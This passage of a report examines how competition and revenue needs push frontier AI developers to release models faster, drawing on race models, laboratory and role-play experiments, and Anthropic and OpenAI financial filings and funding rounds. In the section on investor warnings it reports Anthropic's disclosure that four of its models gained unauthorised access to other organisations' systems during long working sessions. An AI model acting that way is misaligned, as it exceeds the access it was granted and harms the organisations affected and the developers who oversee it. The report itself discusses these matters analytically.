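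The 168-day head start depends heavily on the assumed cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues couldn't observe that cost, so they chose a value for which the best choice is neither immediate release nor the longest possible delay. The head start shrinks as the cost rises, and it falls to 84 days if there is one flaw to fix instead of two. A panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated what each model can do. Early access was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulations that varied these estimates, so the case for some head start is stronger than the case for any particular length.

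The developer in this model has no rivals and gives the defenders' welfare full weight. A competitor's launch would probably shorten the head start, because the developer would then also lose customers each week it waited. If the competitor released an equally capable model to everyone, attackers could use that one, and waiting would no longer protect anybody.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

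*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a race is due to competition for commercial leadership. In its model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on building stronger models. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

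When the labs race, each puts half its compute into this research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

Gan explains the gap by calculating how much an extra month must reduce risk before a lab accepts the delay. Under the common rule, the month is worth taking if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab accepts it only for a reduction of about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from the same discounting, 0.005 from each lab counting only a third of the danger its speed adds, and 0.075 from the contest for the prize.

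If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement the common rule would bring. The contest accounts for less of the improvement if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research. That change alone cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then provides the remaining 39% of the improvement. Averaged over the two possible orders of these changes, the contest accounts for about 65% of the improvement. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

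These percentages rest on assumptions and judgment rather than measurements of the AI industry. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research and set the strength of the contest to match. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. The model also excludes sales during the takeoff period from the labs' payoffs, so it doesn't capture the need for revenue.

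Gan also finds that a lab achieves little by holding back alone. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Labs also offset part of the benefit of extra safety work by going faster. If every lab raises the share of compute it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs increase their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to about 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several developers signed in September 2026, not to slow the race. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

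### Whether more competitors make things worse

The table shows which models are about release and what each implies about the number of competitors.

| Model | What a company chooses | Release or development | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Level of precautions | Development | Usually more risk, but sometimes less |
| *To regulate or not* | Whether to take precautions | Development | Basic version has two companies |
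| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Split between speed and safety | Development | More risk |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed of progress | Development, with a fixed lag before release in one version | Only two companies |
| Landolt and colleagues | Head start for defenders | Release | Only one developer |
| Gan | Share of compute for research | Development | More risk in the cases calculated |

The effect of a new competitor depends partly on whether it adds resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own compute, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Those figures assume that an extra lab adds danger only by making the others go faster. If each lab adds its own danger, the labs may slow down as their number grows beyond three, but the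 total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

In Gan's model, competition does no harm if every lab publishes its research findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and labs choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, open releases are delayed and leave some research private, so part of the race would remain.

These results can be reconciled with the launch models, in which a company in a distant third place doesn't change anyone's launch date. Gan's labs are all equally strong, so each newcomer is a serious contender. When teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know everyone's capability, the leader's precautions depend only on its lead over the runner-up. A weak newcomer doesn't affect those precautions, and extra teams raise the risk only because they make a close runner-up more likely. A leading developer would therefore feel more pressure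 from one close rival than from several distant ones.

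## Laboratory races and simulated AI races

The race models assume that companies work out their best move and expect their rivals to do the same, but real people may not. To find out, economists have had volunteers race each other for small sums of money, and AI researchers have run role-playing games in which people act as AI companies and governments.

### Investing before a rival does

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, ran an experiment that closely resembles a launch decision. Each of 72 undergraduates watched the value of an investment change on a screen. It started at 50 points and moved up or down by 3% five times a second, with a rise slightly more likely than a fall. A player who pressed the space bar received the current value minus a cost of between 50 and 80 points. The opportunity could also vanish at any moment, in which case a player who was still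 waiting got nothing.

Players began with ten rounds alone, then played 25 rounds in groups of three that changed each round. Only the first person in each group to invest earned anything. Players knew their own cost but not their rivals', and they learned who had invested, and when, only after the round ended.

The median player invested at a value of about 66 or 67 when competing, compared with 80 when alone in one version of the game and 87 when alone in another, where opportunities lasted longer on average. In the version of the paper published in 2010, the economists wrote that competition "drastically lowers" the value at which people invest.

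The competitive result was close to the theoretical prediction. When playing alone, people should have waited until the investment was worth 1.5 or 1.8 times its cost, depending on the version, but most invested well before that.

When players were alone, they waited longer in the version where waiting paid better. With rivals, they showed no detectable difference in waiting time between the two versions, again as the theory predicts. If companies behave the same way, a developer that would gain a lot from further testing may release its model no later than one that would gain little.

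Anderson and colleagues didn't test other numbers of rivals, but their theory suggests that a player with cost C and n rivals should invest when the value reaches about (nC + 80)/(n + 1). For a cost of 60, that threshold is 70 with one rival, 67 with two and 63 with five. A player with no rivals should wait until the value is at least 90, so the first rival lowers the threshold more than the next four combined.

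Players also became hastier with practice, which the theory doesn't predict. At first they waited for a profit of 7 or 8 points, but by the last competitive round this had fallen to an estimated 3 or 4 points. The drop came largely after rounds in which a rival had beaten them, though being beaten explained less than 5% of the variation in how players adjusted.

Players may have kept investing hastily after the competition ended. In the version where opportunities lasted longer, players who went back to playing alone invested at an average value of 79, compared with 96 before they had met any rivals. In the other version, the average hardly changed.

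### Whether leaders or followers try harder

*Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers' patent-race model, which predicts that leaders invest more than followers and that both invest more in a close race. The results gave the model "only limited support". Leaders invested no more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and a wide gap did not leave only one player competing seriously. Tied players invested more near the finish, but players in general invested more as they progressed, so rivalry may not have been the reason.

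AI companies compete over a series of models, so a race with several prizes and no fixed end is a better comparison. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) examined such races in theory and in an experiment. In theory, a small change in the conditions can decide whether competition continues or one firm becomes an entrenched leader. Players in the experiment reacted much less to such changes, and in most versions one of them became an entrenched leader.

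Players invested most when they were close together. *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), an earlier version of the study, explains this mainly with a model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The model includes no special concern about the rival, even though the pattern looks like a response to competition.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, also found that tied players made the most effort. Leaders came second and followers last, the order Harris and Vickers predicted. The laboratory results therefore give reasonable support to the prediction that close races produce more effort, but the evidence on how leaders and followers compare conflicts. All three experiments measured spending on research, so they provide little evidence about how soon a company would release a finished product.

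### Choosing between safe and unsafe development

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 340 people recruited online each played a company racing one rival to develop a technology. Players could gain speed by taking risks. Han had earlier helped build the models in which companies copy whatever has worked for others.

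In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both made the same choice, each earned 1 point for Safe or 2 for Unsafe. If they chose differently, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

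A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The table shows a player's average payoff, in points, for a nine-round race under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe |
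|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The failure of the first doesn't show that people ignore danger, because the last column of the table suggests that players in the 60% and 90% groups faced similar temptations. Against a careful rival, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize and added little risk.

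The 10% group, which the researchers added later, probably chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups. The test statistics suggest this, although a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

Players also seemed to copy their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that they would choose Unsafe next were nearly twice as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their main predictions had failed, so it needs to be tested on new data. When they account for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, the odds rise by only about a third, and chance could plausibly explain the increase.

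The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

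The rules may also explain why players who were behind chose Unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and collect more points each round. A real company that is behind doesn't have this protection, since its product can still fail or cause harm.

Every player in this experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. Anderson and colleagues could measure the effect of competition because their players also played alone.

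### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. The teams are trying to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, they choose policies and decide what research to pursue, openly or in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

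Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, though five at effective altruism conferences had 20 to 60. The groups included AI company staff, insurers, think tanks and university classes. In at least 39 of the 43 sessions, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

When all research was public, the companies in the games almost always ended up racing. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners near the end. No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some games went better because players had paused development earlier.

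In simulated AI races, agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one party usually broke them in secret. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn.

The simulated companies' racing is weak evidence about real companies, because the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments stepped in. They also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality. Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed the recollections of three facilitators, who had helped to design the game, had run the sessions and also co-wrote the paper. The facilitators had filled in written reports for only 17 of the 43 games.

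The players' refusal to delay deployment is more informative, since they had a clear alternative and many knew about the risks. But a team that held back on the final turn had no later turn to deploy in. A real company that delays a release by three months gives up much less, because it can still sell its model afterwards.

### What carries over to AI companies

The most reliable laboratory result is that people move earlier when a rival could take the prize. This is likely to hold for AI developers too, because it agrees with the theory and with the hospital data on MRI scanners. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because the second player to invest in Anderson and colleagues' experiment earned nothing, while a developer that launches second can still find customers. The researchers suggested a future version in which the first player receives only part of the value, which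 would be a better guide to AI releases.

Their players also met different rivals every round, so they couldn't build up trust or punish someone for rushing. AI developers face the same few competitors for years, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies in that situation can hold back together. Anderson and colleagues noted that people try to collude in many other experiments with only two competitors. Two leading AI developers might therefore hurry less than the groups of three did, at least if each could see what the other was doing.

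The stakes in the investment game were tiny. Players earned an average of $19.56, and using a simple rule of thumb instead of the best strategy cost them less than a cent per round. An AI company has far more reason to analyse its decision carefully, but it also gets much less practice. The students played 25 competitive rounds in one sitting, while a developer may release only a few major models a year. If companies also learn to hurry by losing to rivals, the habit could take years to develop.

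None of the laboratory players needed to win one round to pay for the next. A student who waited too long usually missed out on about a dollar or less and started again, whereas a developer that releases a model late may have less money to train its successor. These experiments therefore test the fear of losing to a rival, but do not measure how much a company's need for revenue would add to that fear.

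## What company filings say about revenue and new models

The best evidence on the need for revenue comes from company accounts, because participants in the laboratory races had no expenses to cover. An American company that sells shares to the public must first publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it contains a serious error or leaves out something important. This makes a prospectus more reliable on figures and contracts than an interview or a leak. The main prospectus for this question is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026. The company added third-quarter results on 2 November and updated its spending commitments on 10 November.

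### Launches and sales

Anthropic charges most of its customers for what they use, and it expects these fees to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Customers who find more uses for a better model pay more straight away, without signing a new contract, and they can cut their spending just as quickly.

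In a confidential draft of its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its services and therefore its revenue. It described its launches as "continuous and overlapping", according to Dagens PS, a Swedish business site summarising Reuters' reporting on the draft. The launches overlap partly because Anthropic sells Claude in several tiers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists four: Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

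More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This share doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic would lose if a model were late, because existing customers also move from old models to new ones. If Anthropic replaced the model in every tier every five months and all customers switched at once, all its revenue would come from models under six months old, even if the launches brought in no extra sales. If it delayed one of those launches, most customers would probably keep paying for the old model until a rival offered something better.

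Revenue growth gives a rough idea of how much of the money was new. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third. The increase of about $12.2 billion is 72% of third-quarter revenue. Some of it would have come without new models, as companies found more work for the old ones, but Anthropic might also have lost some first-quarter customers if it had launched nothing. The comparison covers six months, much longer than the few extra weeks of testing a developer might consider.

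Falling prices also shorten the time in which a new model sells well. The price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, according to data from the investment research firm Morningstar. Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September. It also warned investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow, Yeni Şafak reported. Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones.

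### What a month's delay might cost

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than its second-quarter revenue, or about 14% growth a month. If all this growth depended on new models, and launching a month late delayed all later growth by a month, sales would be about 12% lower. At the third-quarter level of sales, that is about $8 billion over a year. This estimate is probably too high for most launches, since some growth has other causes, but it would be too low if a rival used the month to win customers permanently.

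The amended prospectus also allows a rough check on the effect of one launch. Anthropic calculates its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, by multiplying usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that the run rate rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later.

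Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, slightly less than its run rate at the end of September. Sales therefore seem to have grown slowly late in the quarter, by perhaps 5% in a month, and then by 14% in October, the first full month with Opus 5.5 on sale. This suggests that the launch helped. But Anthropic calculates revenue and run rate differently, demand may also have picked up after the summer, and OpenAI had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October.

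A launch doesn't guarantee faster growth. Quarterly growth was 132% in the first quarter and 144% in the second, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), so the later figure of 47% was a sharp slowdown. Besides the unpopular models, thezvi mentions customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data when they use Fable.

### How easily large customers could leave

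Two customers brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, Dagens PS reported. In the first nine months of 2026, the top five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue, and none accounted for more than 10%, according to Financial Express (2026). Their combined share was worth about $8.3 billion. Anthropic now depends less on any one customer, but many of its largest customers still don't have long-term contracts.

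Besides contracts, the difficulty of switching tools can keep customers with a developer. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from before the public filing, argues that companies have built the coding tool Claude Code so deeply into their software work that they would keep using it even if a rival had a better model. The note estimates that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to twelve months, while barriers to switching last longer. If that is right, Anthropic could release a model a few weeks late without losing many of its coding customers. A developer whose customers can switch by changing a line of code would be less able to delay.

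### Whether Anthropic could run out of money soon

Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. The company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. CNN Chile gave a similar figure of $132 billion for the end of September. Anthropic's debt was only $6.2 billion, according to NDTV Profit.

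Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. The company had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the charge arose because the amount it owed the noteholders grew with its valuation.

Compute bills are growing. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to the end of September 2027, according to Observer. If its revenue stayed at the level of the most recent quarter, it would bring in about $68 billion over a year, slightly less than these commitments alone.

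Anthropic must also pay for staff, partners and marketing. Its half-year and nine-month accounts imply it spent about $7.7 billion in the third quarter on everything except compute, or about $31 billion a year. If sales stopped growing, it would therefore spend about $34 billion more than it took in over the next year. It would still have about $98 billion, before counting any money from its share sale. If sales fell by half, it would have about $64 billion.

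This calculation leaves out a tax bill of about $3.8 billion on employees' shares and the compute that Anthropic buys without a long commitment. Neither is likely to use up what remains, so Anthropic should not run short within the year. Lenders see some risk over a longer period. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, according to thezvi.

### The bills due by 2030

Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion, and it expects about $451.6 billion of that to fall due by the end of 2030. The table compares those payments with the money Anthropic would have available from October 2026 to December 2030 if sales stopped growing. Figures are in billions of dollars and exclude the share sale.

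| | Sales stay at the third-quarter level | Sales stay at the October run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments due | 452 | 452 |
| Other costs, at the third-quarter rate | 130 | 130 |
| Revenue | 288 | 344 |
| Cash and short-term investments at the start | 132 | 132 |
| Shortfall | 162 | 106 |

Anthropic needs growth, new investors or lower costs before the decade ends. The planned share sale would raise about $84.6 billion, according to Observer, which would cover about half of the larger shortfall. Without the sale, revenue growth of about 20% a year from the third-quarter level would close the gap if other costs stayed flat. Those costs would probably rise as the company grew, so the required growth rate is probably higher. Even so, it is probably far below Anthropic's usual growth, since revenue rose 47% in a single disappointing quarter.

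On these figures, Anthropic could slow its releases somewhat and still honour its existing contracts, but it would then fall short of its own plans. According to Dagens PS, the valuation its owners hoped for depends on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028, which is nearly three times the third-quarter level. Anthropic also told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to generate the cash for its commitments, and thezvi expects it to need more compute than it has already ordered.

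One late launch makes little difference to sums of this size, but being late with every model would matter more, because each period of slower growth leaves a company with a smaller base to grow from. The company would also have to decide how much compute to order before it knew whether customers would return. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic must book much of its capacity years in advance, without knowing how much customers will use.

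### How firm the commitments are

Anthropic could probably avoid part of the $900.9 billion. From 2027, it can end a lease of computing power from SpaceX with 90 days' notice (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*), but a $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036.

The option to leave SpaceX matters because Anthropic has greatly enlarged its arrangements there. They could now cost up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That monthly rate comes to about $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic spends annually on everything except compute. If Anthropic could cancel all of it, it could largely close the gap in a bad year, but it would have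 fewer chips for training models and serving customers.

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments differ mostly because they count different contracts. Yeni Şafak gives at least $417 billion for chips and servers that Anthropic has agreed to rent since late 2025 and must pay for regardless of how its business does. Muppidi and Hirsch added up the contracts in the October filing, including some that Anthropic can cancel, and got up to $807 billion. In early November, the company put the total at $895.4 billion. According to National Law Review, that excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under arrangements with no fixed amount. Because some contracts can be canceled and some payments depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver, the table above probably overstates what Anthropic couldn't avoid paying. However, a company that wants to stay at the frontier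 is unlikely to cancel much.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares, so outsiders have less information about its finances. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

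OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025. Anthropic spent about $2.76 per dollar that year, on revenue of $4.59 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending had fallen to $1.03 per dollar of revenue because its sales grew much faster than its costs.

The roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 is almost four times its 2025 revenue. To pay for compute from sales alone, the company would have had to nearly quadruple its revenue within a year, before paying any staff. OpenAI probably entered 2026 with a more urgent need for money than Anthropic has now. That doesn't mean it had to hurry each release, since it could also raise money from investors. (An operating loss also isn't the same as cash spent, because companies count shares given to staff as a cost.)

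A press report of OpenAI's run rate is useful only if it gives a date and a method. Anthropic's annualized sales in autumn 2026 are $68 billion based on third-quarter revenue, $71 billion based on September's run rate and $81 billion based on October's. Two correct reports about a fast-growing company can therefore differ by $10 billion or more. Such reports also leave out costs, so they can't show whether the company is short of money.

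SpaceX is a different case because it earns money by renting chips to a rival. According to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side could leave with 90 days' notice. The enlarged arrangements will bring in about two and a half times as much. A developer that rents out its chips can earn money from them before its own models are ready, so it has less reason to rush those models out to pay for the chips. But SpaceX also gives up capacity it could have used to improve its own model.

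### What a warning to investors can prove

Muppidi and Hirsch counted 94 pages describing risks in Anthropic's 335-page October filing. Lawyers try to make these pages complete because investors find it harder to sue over a problem the company warned them about. thezvi calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate". A warning therefore shows that someone thought a problem was possible, but it shows very little about how likely the problem is.

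Anthropic warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reported. This fits the race models, in which precautions slow a company down. But the warning doesn't show that Anthropic has lost any time to safety work, or that it has ever cut a test short. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) quotes a similarly cautious warning that revenue growth "may not be sustainable", which almost any fast-growing company could say.

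Disclosures about past events are better evidence. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had disclosed delaying the training of a powerful new model over security concerns. The company therefore accepted at least one delay despite its need for growth, though it delayed training rather than the release of a finished model. Anthropic also told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, in sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A developer can lose customers over incidents like these, which gives it a commercial reason to test for longer.

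Officials at the US Securities and Exchange Commission may ask a company to support its claims or give more detail before it sells shares. National Law Review describes comparing successive drafts to find passages that may have drawn such questions. Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in the first confidential draft, five revisions and the October filing, and filled it in only on 2 November. A company may also change its wording because its business has changed, so a revision alone doesn't prove that officials objected.

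According to Dagens PS, Anthropic told investors that the market will reward reliable and safe AI, but also that safety work takes a lot of resources and has an uncertain return. Both statements serve Anthropic's interest in looking responsible to investors without promising that caution will be profitable.

The warnings deserve more weight where the company's own numbers support them. Anthropic's numbers support its statement that it needs more revenue to meet its commitments, since flat sales would leave it more than $100 billion short by 2030 without new funding or lower bills. The best available figure on safety is its share of compute. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic said that about 6% of its research compute went to safety during a sample week in July. If that week was typical, safety work takes few chips away from other research. Holding back a finished model while staff test it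 would have a larger commercial cost, which the compute figure doesn't measure.

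## What funding rounds and share prices show

Anthropic would need more than $100 billion of outside money by 2030 if its sales stayed flat, and OpenAI already spends far more than it earns. Both companies therefore have to persuade investors as well as customers. If investors pay more for a company that has just launched a strong model, a developer has a reason to launch its next model before raising money.

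### Launches in the two months before a round

The table lists 14 major investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Beside each is a flagship launch from the 60 days before the announcement, if there was one. Dates and amounts come from the companies' announcements, but some valuations, including most of xAI's, come from press reports.

| Date | Developer | Amount | Valuation | Flagship launch in the previous 60 days |
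|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Jan 2023 | OpenAI | About $10bn, from Microsoft | About $29bn | ChatGPT, 54 days before |
| 25 Sep 2023 | Anthropic | Up to $4bn, from Amazon | Not published | None |
| 27 Mar 2024 | Anthropic | $2.75bn, from Amazon | About $18.4bn | Claude 3, 23 days before |
| 26 May 2024 | xAI | $6bn | $24bn | Grok-1.5, 59 days before |
| 2 Oct 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6bn | $157bn | o1-preview, 20 days before |
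| 23 Dec 2024 | xAI | $6bn | About $50bn | None |
| 3 Mar 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7 days before |
| 31 Mar 2025 | OpenAI | Up to $40bn | $300bn | GPT-4.5, 32 days before |
| 2 Sep 2025 | Anthropic | $13bn | $183bn | Claude Opus 4.1, 28 days before |
| 6 Jan 2026 | xAI | $20bn | About $230bn | Grok 4.1, 50 days before |
| 12 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn | $380bn | Claude Opus 4.6, 7 days before |
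| 31 Mar 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn | $852bn | GPT-5.4, 26 days before |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn | $965bn | Claude Mythos Preview (limited access), 51 days before |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | $117.6bn, from its share sale and a private placement | About $1.5tn | Fable 5.2, 10 days before |

(The table leaves out SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, because its investors were also buying a rocket and satellite business.)

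Twelve of the 14 investments followed a flagship launch within 60 days, at least seven of them within 30 days. But developers launch so many models that this could easily be chance. If launches come at random, once every T days on average, the probability that a period of d days contains at least one is 1 − e^(−d/T).

| Average gap between launches | Chance of a launch in the previous 30 days | Chance of a launch in the previous 60 days |
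|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 22% | 39% |
| 60 days | 39% | 63% |
| 30 days | 63% | 86% |

If a developer launched a model every 30 days on average, about 12 of 14 funding rounds would come within 60 days after a launch, even if the people planning launches knew nothing about the fundraising. Anthropic's pace in autumn 2026 was not far from that. It released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 48 days apart, and it also sells two other tiers of model.

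The early rounds are slightly more informative, because in 2023 and 2024 each developer launched a flagship only about every four months. Four of the six investments from those years came within 60 days after a launch. Chance alone would produce four or more about 17% of the time, so this is weak evidence at best.

Announcement dates are also a poor guide to when investors decided to invest. OpenAI announced $110 billion of its 2026 round on 27 February, six days before it launched GPT-5.4, and gave the final total on 31 March. The table therefore counts GPT-5.4 as a launch before the round, although investors had promised most of the money before the model launched.

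A fairer test would compare the weeks before each round with the weeks after it. If developers hurried launches to raise money, launches should be more common before a round than after it. OpenAI launched GPT-4 fifty days after the Microsoft investment and its reasoning model o3 sixteen days after the $300 billion round, so a window after each round would also include many launches.

### OpenAI's pitch after GPT-6 Astra

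A company's statements to investors are better evidence of this pressure than the dates of its launches and funding rounds. In October 2026, OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*. It reported annualised revenue of $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year. The launch was part of OpenAI's case to investors, though the company also credited price cuts on its cheaper models with raising usage.

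OpenAI wanted funding commitments before Anthropic listed its shares in mid-November. The two companies were approaching many of the same investors, and one person familiar with the talks said OpenAI hoped to finish before investors could use Anthropic's accounts to compare the two. That explains why OpenAI hurried to raise money, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had rushed to release Astra, which it had begun to roll out in early September.

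OpenAI gave up a launch that would have fallen in the middle of its fundraising. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* recounts that the company pulled GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding that the model did not meet its safety standards. This suggests that raising money does not dictate release dates. But the decision may also have made commercial sense, because a model that misbehaved in public might have frightened investors more than the missing launch did.

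A dispute over revenue figures hurt the pitch. Investors had calculated in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $40 billion. When the company later told them that revenue had grown by 70%, they arrived at roughly $70 billion, which was $20 billion too high. Business Today attributes the error to investors who applied Anthropic's method of calculating revenue to OpenAI. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, blames OpenAI for giving them the higher number. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and the data-centre company CoreWeave fell after the correction, so investors evidently cared about OpenAI's revenue even though they couldn't yet buy its shares on an exchange.

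In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 25 October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026), whose sources called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing. By 6 November it had reportedly raised part of the round, $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). On 1 December it was still trying to complete the round, which it had cut to $20 billion, according to *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (Exame, 2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting.

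OpenAI's earlier rounds had usually beaten their targets, but this one fell short within three months of a flagship launch. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic, and investors questioned why the two companies should have similar valuations. Landymore adds that they complained about opaque accounts and how fast OpenAI was spending. Shares in AI companies were generally falling at the time, which probably made these problems worse.

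### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's expected valuation fell before its listing. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth $2 trillion. After Anthropic told them on 14 October that its growth had slowed sharply in the third quarter, some discussed a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say*.

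Investors cut their estimate by about a quarter once they saw slower growth, even though Anthropic had released a strong new model, Opus 5.5, three weeks earlier.

The estimate dropped again after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November. The Paypers (2026) reports talk of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, with some investors considering $1.1 trillion. This second drop had little to do with Anthropic's models. All these figures come from prospective buyers of the shares, who stood to gain from a lower price.

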